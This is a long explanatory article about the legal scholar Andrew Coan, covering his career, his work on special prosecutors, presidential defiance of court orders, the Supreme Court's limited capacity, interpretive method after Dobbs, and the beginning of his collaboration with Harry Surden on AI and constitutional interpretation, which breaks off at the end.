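# Andrew Coan: his career and his work on the Constitution, the Supreme Court and artificial intelligence

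## Who is Andrew Coan?

Andrew Coan is an American legal scholar who holds the Milton O. Riepe Chair in Constitutional Law at the University of Arizona. In his best-known work, *Rationing the Constitution* (2019), he argues that the small number of cases the Supreme Court can hear shapes the law it makes. The law professor Maggie Blackhawk (2019) wrote in *Andrew Coan and Legal Process* that this thesis "becomes obvious the moment of its utterance". Coan has also written about special prosecutors and presidents who might defy the courts, and, with Harry Surden of the University of Colorado, about whether artificial intelligence can interpret the Constitution for judges.

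Much of this work concerns judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws and government actions that violate the Constitution. Lawyers have long disagreed about how judges should read the Constitution when they use that power. Originalism is the view that judges should follow the meaning the text had for the public when it was adopted. Living constitutionalism is the view that constitutional meaning may develop over time through precedent (the courts' own earlier decisions) and judgment. Formalists stress that law can settle cases without the judge's own moral and political views, while realists stress that law often leaves cases open, so that judges must use moral or political judgment. The work with Surden involves large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT or Claude that have learned from vast amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language.

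### Career

Coan earned a bachelor's degree in English and philosophy from the University of Wisconsin-Madison in 2000, and tied for first in his class, according to his CV. His thesis was on politics, pleasure and value in literary theory, according to his University of Arizona profile. He graduated from Stanford Law School in 2005 and then clerked for a year for Judge Richard Posner of the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. Posner, who sat on that court from 1981 to 2017, was one of the most cited legal writers in the country and helped found the economic analysis of law. He called himself a pragmatist, thought judges should consider the consequences of their decisions, and had little patience with formalism.

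After the clerkship, Coan returned to Stanford for two years as the law school's first James C. Gaither Fellow. He joined the Wisconsin law faculty in 2008, spent 2009-10 as a visiting professor at Michigan, and received tenure in 2013. He moved to Arizona the following year.

Coan has directed the William H. Rehnquist Center on the Constitutional Structures of Government at the University of Arizona since 2019, after five years as its associate director. He was the law school's associate dean for research from 2020 to 2024 and has held the Riepe Chair, an endowed professorship, since 2022. In 2024 the school named him its Distinguished Legal Scholar, an award given to one faculty member a year for research and for contributions to the college's intellectual life. He teaches constitutional law, federal courts and a seminar in constitutional theory. Oxford University Press plans to publish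 his third book, *Enumerationism*, written with David S. Schwartz, in early 2027. Its subtitle uses the word "myth" for the limits that the Constitution's list of federal powers supposedly sets.

According to his contributor biography at Take Care, a legal blog, a central goal of Coan's scholarship is to ground theories of what the law should be in the empirical realities of American law and politics. This aim is clear in his work on the presidency, where he repeatedly asks what happens if a president who can ignore a legal constraint decides to do so.

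### "Prosecuting the President"

Coan's book *Prosecuting the President* is about special prosecutors, lawyers from outside the ordinary chain of command whom the executive branch appoints to investigate high officials, sometimes including the president. Oxford University Press published it in January 2019, though the law school's faculty page gives 2018 in one place. Coan wrote it for general readers, and it was a finalist for the American Bar Association's Silver Gavel Award.

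Coan starts the book from the question of why presidents so often put up with investigators they can dismiss. In 1974 a special prosecutor's investigation drove Richard Nixon from office, although no law had obliged Nixon to appoint an outside prosecutor and none, on Coan's account, stopped him from shutting the investigation down. In 1978 Congress provided for a prosecutor whom the president could not easily fire, but it abandoned that arrangement in 1999, after the impeachment of Bill Clinton. Presidents can now once again dismiss the people who investigate them.

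In *Prosecuting the President*, an essay adapted from the book, Coan (2019) argues that special prosecutors are "catalysts for democracy". Their investigations make misconduct visible, which allows the public to punish the president politically. A president who expects a severe public backlash for dismissing a special prosecutor will not do so. This protection is therefore political, and Coan calls it powerful but fragile. He also sees some justification for the president's power to dismiss special prosecutors. In the University of Arizona's *Q&A with "Prosecuting the President" Author Andrew Coan* (2019), he points out that they can abuse their power too and should answer to someone, preferably an elected official. He considers the president the logical choice and "arguably the only constitutional one".

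The protection can fail, as it did for the first special prosecutor. In 1875 Treasury Secretary Benjamin Bristow uncovered the Whiskey Ring, a conspiracy in which distillers in St. Louis and other cities under-reported their output and split the tax savings with federal officials. President Ulysses S. Grant appointed John B. Henderson, a former senator known for his independence, to prosecute. Henderson convicted the ring's local boss, General John McDonald, and dozens of others. According to Prologue Magazine, the journal of the National Archives, a grand jury also indicted Orville Babcock, Grant's chief of staff and close friend, that December for conspiracy to defraud the Treasury.

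Babcock persuaded Grant that the investigation was an attack on the presidency itself. When Henderson hinted in a closing argument that Grant might have helped the conspirators, Grant fired him on the eve of Babcock's trial. Grant appointed a successor, but in February 1876 he testified under oath for the defense at the White House, with the chief justice presiding. The jury acquitted Babcock after two hours. In the book excerpt published in Time, Coan says that public pressure forced Henderson's appointment but was too weak to protect him afterward. Republican newspapers attacked the prosecutor and gave party loyalists a sympathetic version of events, and Grant suffered no personal political damage.

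Nixon had the same power a century later and used it to have Archibald Cox, the first Watergate prosecutor, fired. The backlash forced him to appoint another credible prosecutor, and the investigation led to his resignation. Coan attributes much of the difference to public norms about official conduct, which had become much stronger since the Gilded Age. The comparison is persuasive as history but hard to use for prediction, because nobody can measure in advance how much public anger will be enough to protect an investigation.

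The book's second half covers the legal questions, and Coan acknowledges that the courts have settled little. He thinks a sitting president probably cannot face criminal charges, might have to testify before a grand jury, and can almost certainly commit obstruction of justice. In 2019 he also took it as certain that prosecutors can indict a former president. The Supreme Court has since limited such prosecutions in *Trump v. United States* (2024), which gave former presidents immunity for at least some of their official acts.

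Take Care held a symposium on the book, and some contributors disagreed with Coan. One reviewer, in *In the End, What Should a Special Prosecutor Do*, doubted that the Constitution forbids indicting a sitting president and came away from the book more willing to consider indictment, whereas Coan puts more hope in democratic politics than in judges and lawyers. Another, in *The Court of Public Opinion*, accepted the public as the judge and argued that a prosecutor should therefore avoid legal technicalities, because voters care less about the fine points of obstruction law than about whether a president was beholden to a foreign power.

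The foreign power was Russia, whose interference in the 2016 election special counsel Robert Mueller was then investigating. Coan applied the book's argument to that inquiry in the press, and his CV lists a dozen such articles between November 2018 and April 2019. The first was "Now It's Up to the Public", in *The Atlantic*, and two days later he retold the Grant and Nixon stories in the *San Francisco Chronicle*. Other articles dealt with the officials who supervised Mueller or were about to. Coan opposed the appointment of Matthew Whitaker as acting attorney general, and in the *Washington Post* he called a memo on the inquiry by William Barr, Trump's nominee for attorney general, "baseless and dangerous". After Barr's confirmation hearing, Coan found his promise not to interfere reassuring, but worded so carefully that Barr could still impede parts of the investigation. Coan thought Mueller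 still had a job because Trump feared the political consequences of firing him, the same explanation he gave for Watergate. Mueller finished his investigation in March 2019.

### "The Appellate Void"

Coan's more recent work on the presidency is about presidents defying judges. *The Appellate Void* (2025), a blog post published that March, describes how a president could lose in a district court, the lowest level of the federal system, ignore the order and not appeal. The higher courts might then have no way to review the case, so the showdown with the Supreme Court that people usually imagine might not happen. Coan developed the idea that October in an essay of the same name for the legal website Lawfare.

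*The Appellate Void*, a Lawfare essay (Coan, 2025), describes a trap created by rules that are each ordinary. The people who sued the government cannot appeal because they won. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to disputes over concrete injuries, and the winners' injury comes from the government's disobedience, not from the judgment.

They also cannot easily ask a higher court for a writ of mandamus, an order commanding an official to perform a duty. Because such a writ against a cabinet secretary would not correct a lower court's error, the law treats the request as a new lawsuit. The Supreme Court can hear new lawsuits only in a few categories, as it held in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), and the federal courts of appeals cannot hear any. The All Writs Act lets courts issue orders in aid of their jurisdiction, but it does not give them jurisdiction they lack. The Supreme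 Court can sometimes take a case before a court of appeals has ruled, but only if the case has already reached the court of appeals.

That leaves the district judge with contempt of court, which means fining or even arresting people who disobey. Coan thinks this remedy is weak against a determined president. Criminal contempt needs a prosecutor, usually a government lawyer who takes direction from the president, and the president can pardon anyone the court convicts. Civil contempt must let the official escape the penalty by complying, which is a problem if the official says they cannot comply without the president's consent. The marshals who enforce court orders report to the attorney general, and the president can remove their leaders at will.

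Coan calls the result a reverse *Marbury*. In the original case, Chief Justice John Marshall established judicial review of acts of Congress while issuing no order that President Jefferson could disobey. In Coan's scenario, a president would use the same limits on the Court's jurisdiction to disobey an order without the Court intervening.

Coan calls a milder version, which requires no defiance, "appellate void lite". In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court barred most universal injunctions, orders that stop the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who never sued. The government can now obey a ruling for the named plaintiffs, keep applying the policy to everyone else, and decline to appeal. Because a district court's decision binds no other court, no precedent forms. Several justices, most notably Elena Kagan, raised this worry at the oral argument. The next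 day, in *The Appellate Void and Trump v. CASA* (2025), Coan wrote that it had always been the strongest practical objection to abolishing universal injunctions. He noted that wherever a class action was unavailable, a policy like Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship could leave millions of people without a remedy.

A president might want to do this because a fight with a district court attracts less attention than a fight with the Supreme Court. Few Americans can name a district judge, and there are 94 district courts. A president who expects to lose on appeal also avoids a nationwide defeat. But Coan acknowledges considerable drawbacks. The government has historically won more than 70 percent of its appeals, and it would give up that chance. Large majorities of the public want presidents to obey court orders. Every administration also needs judges daily, for example to approve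 search warrants and wiretaps, and judges who have stopped trusting the government may stop giving it the benefit of the doubt.

Coan finds a weakness in each possible countermeasure. A judge could deny the plaintiffs some small part of what they asked for, so that they have something to appeal, but that would be a strange and legally dubious reason for a ruling. Advocacy groups could file some cases before judges friendly to the administration, hoping to lose and then appeal, but the government could defeat the plan by conceding or settling. Higher courts might intervene under the All Writs Act where disobedience would destroy any future appeal, as when the government is about to deport someone, but few cases are like that. The legal scholar David Noll is more hopeful about the district courts' own powers, including personal fines collected through state procedures, professional sanctions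 against government lawyers, and the use of court deputies other than the marshals. Coan accepts that these would let courts prolong a fight, but replies that most are untested in modern practice and that judges have hardly ever used personal fines against the federal government.

Events so far fit the milder version better than open defiance. Coan's main example is a set of executive orders against law firms. Judges began blocking them in March 2025. More than six months later, according to the legal news site Law Dork, the Justice Department had "fastidiously" kept the four cases away from the Supreme Court. The government apparently obeyed the rulings protecting the firms that sued, while other firms settled under the threat of similar orders. It eventually appealed. *DOJ Changes Course*, by the former federal prosecutor Joyce Vance, recounts that the government later moved to drop the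 appeals, then reversed itself the next day. Techdirt's *DOJ Un-Drops Its Appeal Against Law Firms* quotes the firms' lawyers, who called the reversal "unexplained". If the government had dropped the appeals, the firms would have kept their victories and no higher court would have ruled on the orders.

Since Coan wrote about contempt, at least one court has used it against a government lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Says Its Lawyers Can't Guarantee Agency Follows Court Orders* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Minnesota did so after Immigration and Customs Enforcement violated court orders, and that the Justice Department took the matter to a federal appeals court. Coan had guessed in his first blog post that the administration would probably appeal such sanctions, as earlier administrations had. Such an appeal involves a higher court, but that court reviews the penalty and need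 not rule on the policy that started the dispute.

Coan's CV of July 2026 still listed the full-length article as forthcoming in the *Cornell Law Review*. According to a note at the end of the Lawfare version, he adapted it from the longer article "with some assistance from Claude 4.5 Sonnet", a large language model made by Anthropic.

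## How does the Supreme Court's limited capacity shape constitutional law?

The Supreme Court can review only a small part of what American governments do. In recent terms it has decided about 60 cases a year after full argument, while the federal courts of appeals, one level below it, have received around 40,000 appeals a year. Lawyers have discussed the Court's small output at least since Henry Hart wrote about it in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1959. In *Rationing the Constitution* (2019), Coan argues that the Court's limited capacity explains much of the content of constitutional law, including the tests judges use to decide whether a law is valid.

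Coan calls the limit judicial capacity, the number of cases a court can decide while keeping to its own professional standards. He distinguishes it from judicial competence (judges' ability to decide well) and judicial independence (their ability to act against dominant political forces). He thought scholars had argued about competence and independence for half a century but had hardly taken capacity seriously.

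Coan first set out the idea in *Judicial Capacity and the Substance of Constitutional Law* (2012), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*. It built on work by Posner, the judge he had clerked for, and by the legal scholars Neil Komesar and Peter Strauss. None of them had been writing mainly about constitutional law. In 2013, Coan applied the idea to federal grants to the states. Coan and Bullard's article *Judicial Capacity and Executive Power* (2016) dealt with the presidency, and the book followed in 2019.

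### Why more litigation would swamp the Court

The federal courts form a pyramid, with the district courts at the bottom, 13 courts of appeals in the middle and one Supreme Court at the top. Only the Supreme Court can settle a question of federal law for the whole country, so it is a bottleneck. But this structure alone does not limit how many cases the Court can decide. Coan points out that the justices could decide an almost unlimited number by flipping coins or leaving the decisions to their law clerks.

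They do neither because they hold to professional standards that require written briefs, oral argument, deliberation and published reasons. Coan estimates that a court working this way can decide at most 150 to 200 cases a year, roughly what the Supreme Court managed at its peak in the early twentieth century. More money or more judges would not raise the figure much. Extra justices would slow deliberation, and extra lower-court judges would produce more conflicting decisions for the Court to resolve.

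The Supreme Court may have less room for new cases than its docket of 60 a year suggests. Coan argues that the docket is small partly because the justices have shaped the law to keep it small. They could also prefer to hear fewer cases, so the number alone proves little. Still, about a hundred more cases a year would bring the Court close to its limit.

The Court's power to refuse almost any case doesn't solve the problem, because the justices also want federal law to be reasonably uniform. They therefore take cases in which the courts of appeals have disagreed. Though no rule requires it, they also take nearly every case in which a lower court has struck down a federal statute. In his *Response to Comments on Rationing the Constitution*, posted on the legal blog Balkinization on October 4, 2019, Coan quotes Justice Kagan on this habit: "anytime another court invalidates a federal statute,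 we'll always take that case".

In most areas of law, these commitments leave the Court a wide choice. Coan compares the Court to a family earning $100,000 a year, which can buy a Lexus if it saves on other things. The Court can likewise allow more lawsuits in one area if it discourages them in another. But the family could not buy a $5 million house however much it saved, and some constitutional doctrines would bring more lawsuits than the Court could handle, even if it discouraged them in other areas.

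One reason is volume. For example, nearly every law treats some people differently from others, so a broad reading of the equal protection guarantee would expose a huge number of laws to challenge. The other is what Coan calls high stakes, meaning that the Court would feel obliged to hear an unusually large share of the cases. As a rough illustration, he suggests that the Court might hear one in 75 serious petitions in an ordinary area, but one in ten where lower courts were striking down federal laws. A thousand petitions would then lead to about 13 cases in the ordinary area and 100 in the high-stakes one.

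When the volume of litigation or the stakes are high enough, the Court lacks the capacity for a test that is both vague and demanding. A demanding test gives challengers a good chance of winning, so more of them sue. Vagueness makes results hard to predict, so the two sides are less likely to settle and lower courts apply the test in different ways. Coan therefore predicts that the Court will defer to the elected branches, adopt clear rules, or do both. Schauer (2019), in *Methodological Quibbles and Their Non-Quibbly Implications*, traces the point about rules to Jeremy Bentham, who recognized more than two centuries ago that clear rules discourage litigation.

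### The power to regulate commerce

Congress's power to regulate commerce among the states is Coan's best example, because so much federal legislation depends on it and any law struck down for exceeding it is a federal law. Many scholars think Congress should use the power for problems that the states cannot solve separately, such as pollution that crosses state lines. Judges could in principle strike down every statute that does not address a serious enough problem of this kind.

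Almost any federal statute would then be open to challenge. Judges would disagree about which problems were serious enough, and whenever one of them struck down a statute, the Supreme Court would feel bound to hear the case. Coan thinks even a hundred successful suits a year would severely strain the Court.

The Court came under this kind of strain in the 1930s, when it read federal power narrowly. In the summer of 1935, more than 100 district judges issued over 1,600 injunctions against New Deal legislation. The Court retreated from its narrow reading in 1937, and Coan doubts that it could have maintained that reading much longer. The more familiar explanations are political, including President Franklin Roosevelt's plan to add justices. The episode does not show how much each pressure mattered.

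In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court limited the commerce power again by striking down a federal ban on guns near schools. It distinguished economic activity, which Congress could still regulate almost freely, from noneconomic activity. Scholars attacked the distinction as arbitrary, since pollution from a backyard incinerator can cross a state line just as pollution from a factory can. But Coan notes that the rule left most federal legislation safe, and that potential challengers could see this in advance. He thinks the Court's limited capacity explains why the majority chose such a crude rule, though he attributes its desire to limit Congress to ideology.

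*United States v. Morrison* (2000) made the rule more rigid by treating regulation of noneconomic activity as almost always invalid. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court considered whether Congress could ban marijuana that patients grew at home for medical use. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wanted judges to ask case by case whether Congress had a persuasive reason for including such activity in a wider scheme. According to Coan, people could have used that test to seek an exemption from virtually any federal law. The majority instead defined economic activity broadly enough to cover the homegrown marijuana, and upheld the ban.

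### How Coan tests the model

The book applies the model to six areas: the commerce power, the spending power, Congress's delegation of power to agencies, presidential administration, equal protection and takings of property. In each, Coan asks whether the Court's decisions are what we would expect if limited capacity constrained it. He also compares his explanation with the leading alternatives, which hold that judges follow legal principle, vote for the policies they prefer, or act strategically with other institutions in mind.

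Equal protection and takings mostly follow the predicted pattern. Courts uphold nearly all government classifications under a very lenient test, with a few clear exceptions such as race. They are similarly lenient toward regulations that reduce the value of property, unless the government physically and permanently occupies the property or destroys all its value. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the justices warned that a rule against laws that merely burden one race more than another would cast doubt on a whole range of tax, welfare and licensing statutes. This warning is useful evidence because it shows the Court considering how far a doctrine would reach, although the justices may have disliked the result for other reasons too.

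Under Coan's model, in the constrained areas either the government must almost always win or judges and litigants must be able to predict the outcome readily. Coan says an area where the Court kept striking down federal laws under an unpredictable test would refute the model, and he knew of none in 2019.

Temporary exceptions are harder to judge, because Coan expects the justices to make mistakes and correct them as cases pile up. In *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), the Court adopted a vague test for laws enforcing the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection and due process against the states. The laws had to be proportionate to the constitutional violations they addressed. The test soon put many statutes in doubt. Coan argues that the Court then turned it into something close to a rule, upholding laws that protected rights that courts already specially protected and rejecting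 others. That reading is reasonable, but Coan does not say how long a correction can take before it counts against his theory. He did make one forecast that others can check, predicting that a 2012 holding on Medicaid would not last long in its original form. The Court had held that Congress unconstitutionally coerced the states by threatening their existing Medicaid money, but it did not say clearly when a condition on a grant becomes coercive.

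### What reformers can expect from courts

The model is discouraging for people who want the Supreme Court to correct the federal government on a large scale. They may have a good argument that a type of law is harmful, but the Court usually cannot adopt a test that requires judges to decide whether each law is harmful. It has to choose between deference, which leaves some bad laws standing, and a crude rule, which strikes down some good ones. Coan thinks this is an important reason to distrust judicial intervention even if judges are wise and well informed. The publisher's description calls the Court "David, not Goliath" (reprinted on the blog Wiener-Rogers New Titles, 2019).

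Reformers have better prospects where the Court is willing to leave most cases to lower courts, as it often is with state and local practices. David Marcus, commenting on Balkinization, pointed out that federal judges supervise parts of dozens of state prison systems and have ordered sweeping changes in foster care. Coan agreed, and said readers should apply his broader remarks about the limits of judicial power only to the constrained areas. His 2012 essay says the rights revolution of the 1950s and 1960s also fits this qualification, because most of the new rights affected only criminal prosecutions.

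### Objections and replies

Balkinization's *Symposium on Andrew Coan, Rationing the Constitution* (2019) gathered eight comments and Coan's reply. Most of the commenters admired the book. Nourse (2019), in *Normative Constitutional Scholarship meets Judicial Capacity*, thought the book's idea might explain more than the established theories that judges vote according to their preferences or act strategically.

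The hardest objection to Coan's capacity argument is that other causes could produce the same decisions. Justices might defer to Congress because they believe in judicial restraint, or adopt clear rules because they value predictability. Coan concedes that these motives explain some decisions and that the evidence often cannot separate their effects from those of limited capacity. But he knows of no theory that explains why such beliefs would lead a changing group of justices to defer for decades and to use clear-cut rules when they did intervene. Ideology, another possible cause, can explain why conservative justices wanted to limit Congress in *Lopez*, but it does not readily explain why they did so little once they had the votes.

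Schauer and Nourse also wanted Coan to compare the constrained areas with ordinary ones. He replied that his method did not require this because he was looking for signs of the cause within each case study. That is a defensible view of case-study research, but the comparison would still be the most convincing evidence. Coan had pointed out in 2012 that the Court uses vague tests more freely for police stops and much of free speech law, where fewer federal statutes are at risk. He accepts that a systematic study of ordinary areas would be valuable.

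In *Judicial Capacities* (2019), the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule raises another objection. He argues that a court free to refuse cases has an incentive to produce too many vague standards, because it can leave the burden of applying them to lower courts and litigants. Coan accepts this for most of the law. But where the Court feels compelled to review most of the important rulings, he thinks it behaves differently because it bears much of the burden itself.

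Aaron-Andrew Bruhl (2019), in a post also titled *Rationing the Constitution*, describes how one Supreme Court decision burdened lower courts. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law as too vague, and prisoners could use the ruling to reopen old sentences. The next year, motions to vacate sentences in the district courts rose by 19,317, or 350 percent. Bruhl thinks Coan's model still holds, since few of these cases needed the Supreme Court's attention, but he asks whether the justices should care so much more about their own workload than about everyone else's. Coan agrees that the Court could not have issued such a decision if it had needed to review even a tenth of the new cases. He also acknowledges that lower courts are under more constant pressure and have had to cut back on oral argument and delegate more work to clerks.

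Vermeule adds that the Court may achieve a lot by threatening to act. If it occasionally strikes down a law for unclear reasons, legislators may become cautious in every area. Coan accepts this reasoning but doubts that it has much effect in practice, because a threat that the Court almost never carries out loses its force. He admits that his belief that Congress is undeterred is impressionistic.

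Aziz Huq observed that clear rules can be drastic. For example, a court could forbid agencies to make binding rules, which would be simple to apply but would upend the federal government. Coan replies that his book discusses this example and that the justices have found such rules too disruptive. He is probably right about the justices, but his reply relies on their preferences as well as their workload, so we can't predict from capacity alone whether the Court will choose deference or a drastic rule.

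Huq and Mariah Zeisberg also doubted that the rules Coan describes are clear, since people can argue endlessly about what counts as economic activity. Coan answers that the Court made clear how little it intended to strike down, even where its wording was uncertain. Lower courts understood this, and by his account the courts of appeals rejected every commerce-power challenge after *Morrison* until the one that became *Raich*.

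Blackhawk pointed out that the other branches of government may welcome a new constitutional limit and stop defending the affected laws, in which case the expected flood of cases may never arrive. Coan calls this an astute point but thinks it will seldom matter, because other parties can often defend a law in the government's place. The prohibition on sex discrimination is a possible exception. The government's chief advocate before the Court had warned about the burden on the courts, and hundreds of federal laws distinguished between men and women, yet the justices were not overwhelmed with cases. Coan attributes this to the prohibition becoming a near-absolute rule within five years, and he agrees that the women's movement also reduced the need for lawsuits.

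The *Wisconsin Law Review* published its own symposium on the book in 2020. One contributor accepted Coan's account of how the Court behaves but pointed out that Congress and the agencies also have limited time and resources. The contributor argued that courts deciding whether to defer should therefore compare the other institution's capacity and competence with their own. This argument is compatible with Coan's 2012 essay, in which he wrote that the failings of other institutions may be worse than those of courts.

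### Later decisions on agencies and guns

Bruhl had suggested testing Coan's model on the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power Congress may hand to agencies. The Court has long required only that a statute give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and almost every statute passes. A stricter and vaguer requirement would expose much of federal regulation to challenge, so the model predicts that the Court will avoid one.

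In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court again upheld a delegation. But *The Nondelegation Doctrine After Gundy* points out that the opinions suggested a majority might soon be willing to consider such challenges. Bruhl thought a strong new doctrine would probably be a powerful counterexample to the model, unless it took the form of a blunt rule. In *Eight Futures of the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2020), Coan outlined eight courses the Court might take and concluded that a "sweeping revolution" was unlikely, according to The Regulatory Review's *Is Most of the Federal Government Unconstitutional?* (2020).

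So far he has been right about that. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court voted six to three to reject a nondelegation challenge to a large federal telecommunications subsidy, and it kept the lenient test. Scholars still disagree about the direction of the law. Coenen (2026), in *The Shaky Structural Foundations of the New Nondelegation Doctrine*, sees the Court moving toward a stricter rule, whereas Keane (2026) complains that it has let Congress delegate more and more broadly. Keane argues that the justices should read statutes literally and enforce the constitutional limit, instead of interpreting statutes in ways that cure possible delegation problems.

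The Court has restricted agencies mainly by interpreting statutes. In *Too Much, Too Quickly?*, Coan (2024) examines the complaint that the Court is changing constitutional law too fast, and concludes that people can hardly assess such change without moral and ideological judgment. One of his examples is the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must be especially clear if it wants an agency to decide matters of great political and economic importance. He calls the doctrine a potent and functionally new tool, so malleable that it seems to let conservative judges strike down almost any regulation they dislike.

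The major questions cases do not refute Coan's model, although they apply a malleable test that the government often loses, which the model seems to rule out. A judge who applies this test strikes down a regulation but leaves the statute in place, so the justices feel less pressure to review the decision. Coan had also said in 2012 that capacity would rarely constrain the Court's reading of statutes, because the Court tolerates more disagreement there. But the cases do make the model less useful for predicting how far the Court will go against the government, since the justices can restrict federal regulation severely without entering the areas the model covers.

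*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) is similar. It ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Bruhl had noted that deference to agencies reduces disagreement among lower courts and so protects the Supreme Court's capacity. Without *Chevron*, judges have more to disagree about, but the Supreme Court can leave most of these disputes to the courts of appeals, much as Vermeule described.

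Gun rights are a harder case for the model because they involve the Constitution itself. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Court told judges to compare gun laws with historical ones instead of weighing them against the government's interests. Coan cites the legal scholar Jacob Charles, who counted more gun laws struck down in the eight months after *Bruen* than in the first few years after the Court recognized an individual right to bear arms in 2008. Most gun laws are state laws, and the justices can tolerate having those struck down. But an appeals court also struck down the federal ban on gun possession by people under domestic-violence restraining orders, and the Supreme Court took the case. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), it upheld the ban by eight votes to one and said that a modern law does not need an exact historical match. The justices kept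 the historical test but made it easier for the government to pass, as they had done with the commerce power in *Raich*.

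## How did Coan come to write about artificial intelligence with Harry Surden?

Coan's CV lists no work on artificial intelligence before 2024. He came to the subject from constitutional theory, where he had argued for about fifteen years that no method of reading the Constitution lets judges avoid making moral and political judgments. With Surden, he asked whether using a computer could let judges avoid those judgments.

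### Choosing a method of interpretation

Coan thinks judges who follow the Constitution's original meaning need a moral or political reason to prefer it to precedent or to their own sense of justice. In *Talking Originalism* (2009), he objected that some originalists define interpretation as the search for original meaning, which only appears to settle how judges should decide cases. A year later he warned that historical argument could give political choices an "insidious veneer of objectivity". In *Toward a Reality-Based Constitutional Theory* (2011), he compared much of constitutional theory to "a recreational debating society" that did little to improve how a complex modern society functions.

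In *The Foundations of Constitutional Theory* (2017), Coan sorted the reasons scholars give for their methods into four kinds. Metaphysical reasons are based on the nature of law or interpretation, such as the premise that judges must interpret the Constitution and never modify it. Procedural reasons concern which institution may fairly make a decision. Substantive reasons are based on how morally good the results are. Positivist reasons are based on what officials in a country already treat as law.

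People who share a method may disagree about the reasons for it and may share reasons with their opponents. An originalist who thinks originalism produces the best results can argue with a pragmatist about which method actually does. The same originalist may be unable to argue productively with another originalist who thinks original meaning is simply what law is, because they disagree about what would count as an argument.

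Michael Coenen reviewed a draft in 2016 for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new scholarship. He noted that Coan found strengths and weaknesses in all four kinds of reason and did not say which was best. But Coan did warn that metaphysical reasons can "mask the role of choice" by treating a disputed premise as a fixed truth. Coenen suspected that most judges and scholars go back and forth between a theory and their views about particular cases, rather than starting from a foundation. If so, moral views influence the choice of method even more directly than Coan's scheme implies.

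Coan applied his view to abortion after *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), in which the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and ended the constitutional right to abortion. The majority said that the Constitution protects a right it does not mention only if that right is deeply rooted in the nation's history and traditions. Many liberal critics called the decision lawless. Coan disagreed, first in a Balkinization post (2022) and then at length in a law review article (2024), both titled *What Is the Matter with Dobbs?* In the article, he calls the decision wrong, "gratuitously cruel" and poorly reasoned, but not lawless.

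His argument starts from the critics' own methods, which generally hold that constitutional liberty should develop along with society's values and that judges must use moral judgment to decide what it protects. Judges can use this approach to defend *Roe* if they think abortion is essential to personal autonomy and equal citizenship, or to reject it if they think abortion is akin to murder. Another Balkinization post, *Interpretive Method in Dobbs and Brown* (2024), makes the same point about several well-known liberal theories.

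According to Coan, precedent does not settle the matter either. A court deciding whether to keep an old ruling weighs people's reliance on it against the importance of correcting a mistake. How judges weigh the two depends largely on what they think of abortion.

In Coan's view, judges' decisions still need plausible support in text, history, precedent or another accepted form of legal argument, and judges must not decide for partisan advantage or for a bribe. He also notes that the Supreme Court never hears thousands of cases because the law leaves no room for reasonable disagreement about them. His claim is about the difficult cases that remain.

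Originalists answer that judges have no authority to impose their own values on the public. The people adopted the Constitution, but they didn't elect federal judges and can rarely undo a constitutional ruling. Originalists therefore think judges should enforce the text's original meaning and keep their own moral views out of their rulings as far as possible. In *Dobbs and the Originalists*, Sachs (2024) defends *Dobbs* as an opinion that an originalist judge could and should have written. In a longer extract on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he adds that the Fourteenth Amendment leaves today's voters more choices if it secures old rights than if it lets judges craft new ones.

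This is a serious argument about democracy, but it is also a moral one, because it depends on who ought to decide such questions. Joel Alicea, who has defended originalism, agrees in *Liberalism and Disagreement in American Constitutional Theory* that the basic dispute is about the justifications for the methods. Opponents can also challenge the appeal to democracy. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, repeat the legal scholar David Strauss's argument that Americans would never let the voters of present-day Norway or Canada decide their most important constitutional debates. Yet those voters, he argues, have more in common with today's Americans than the people who wrote and ratified most of the Constitution.

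An originalist could accept that the choice of method is moral and still defend choosing originalism, because once judges adopt it, history might settle most cases without further moral judgment. To answer this argument, Coan has to show that history often leaves cases unsettled.

### The original meaning of federal power

Coan has tried to show this with David S. Schwartz, who wrote a 2019 book on *McCulloch v. Maryland*, the 1819 decision that upheld Congress's power to charter a national bank. Many lawyers consider it settled that the original Constitution limited Congress to the powers it lists. Coan and Schwartz asked whether the public that ratified the Constitution understood the list that way.

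They published their answer in *Interpreting Ratification* (2023) and *The Original Meaning of Enumerated Powers* (2024). Coan summarized both papers on Balkinization in *The Burdens of Judgment* (2023). He wrote that many members of the ratifying public thought the list was complete but many did not, so its original meaning is "fundamentally indeterminate". Coan cites this research in the article with Surden, which mentions that Alexander Hamilton, as Treasury secretary, argued for a broader reading that gave Congress the powers normally inherent in a sovereign government, even if the text did not list them. Prominent opponents of ratification had read the Constitution the same way.

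The University of San Diego's center for the study of originalism chose the second paper as one of eight to discuss at its annual conference in February 2023.

Coan thinks this research suggests, though it does not prove, that most contested constitutional questions are equally open, in which case rigorous originalism could settle almost none of them. One dispute, even a central one, is not much evidence for so broad a claim. The result also depends on how much of the original public must have agreed on a meaning. Lawrence Solum, a leading originalist, has suggested somewhere between 60 and 90 percent. Historical evidence would settle more questions if the threshold were lower, and Coan and Surden point out that scholars are not close to agreeing on where to set it.

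*Enumerationism*, due in early 2027, will present the full case. Its subtitle, *The Myth of Limited Enumerated Powers*, sounds more confident than the articles' finding of indeterminacy.

In the 2023 post, Coan connected the research with Schwartz to his work on *Dobbs*. He argued that precedent could not remove moral judgment from the abortion case and that original meaning could not remove it from debates over federal power. He called this "hardly news" but thought people would always find the idea of escaping moral judgment attractive. The post does not mention ChatGPT, which had been available for less than a year.

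### Harry Surden's work on computers and law

Surden teaches law at Colorado and is associate director of CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics (the application of computing to law). More than a decade before ChatGPT, he was writing about whether computers could do legal analysis.

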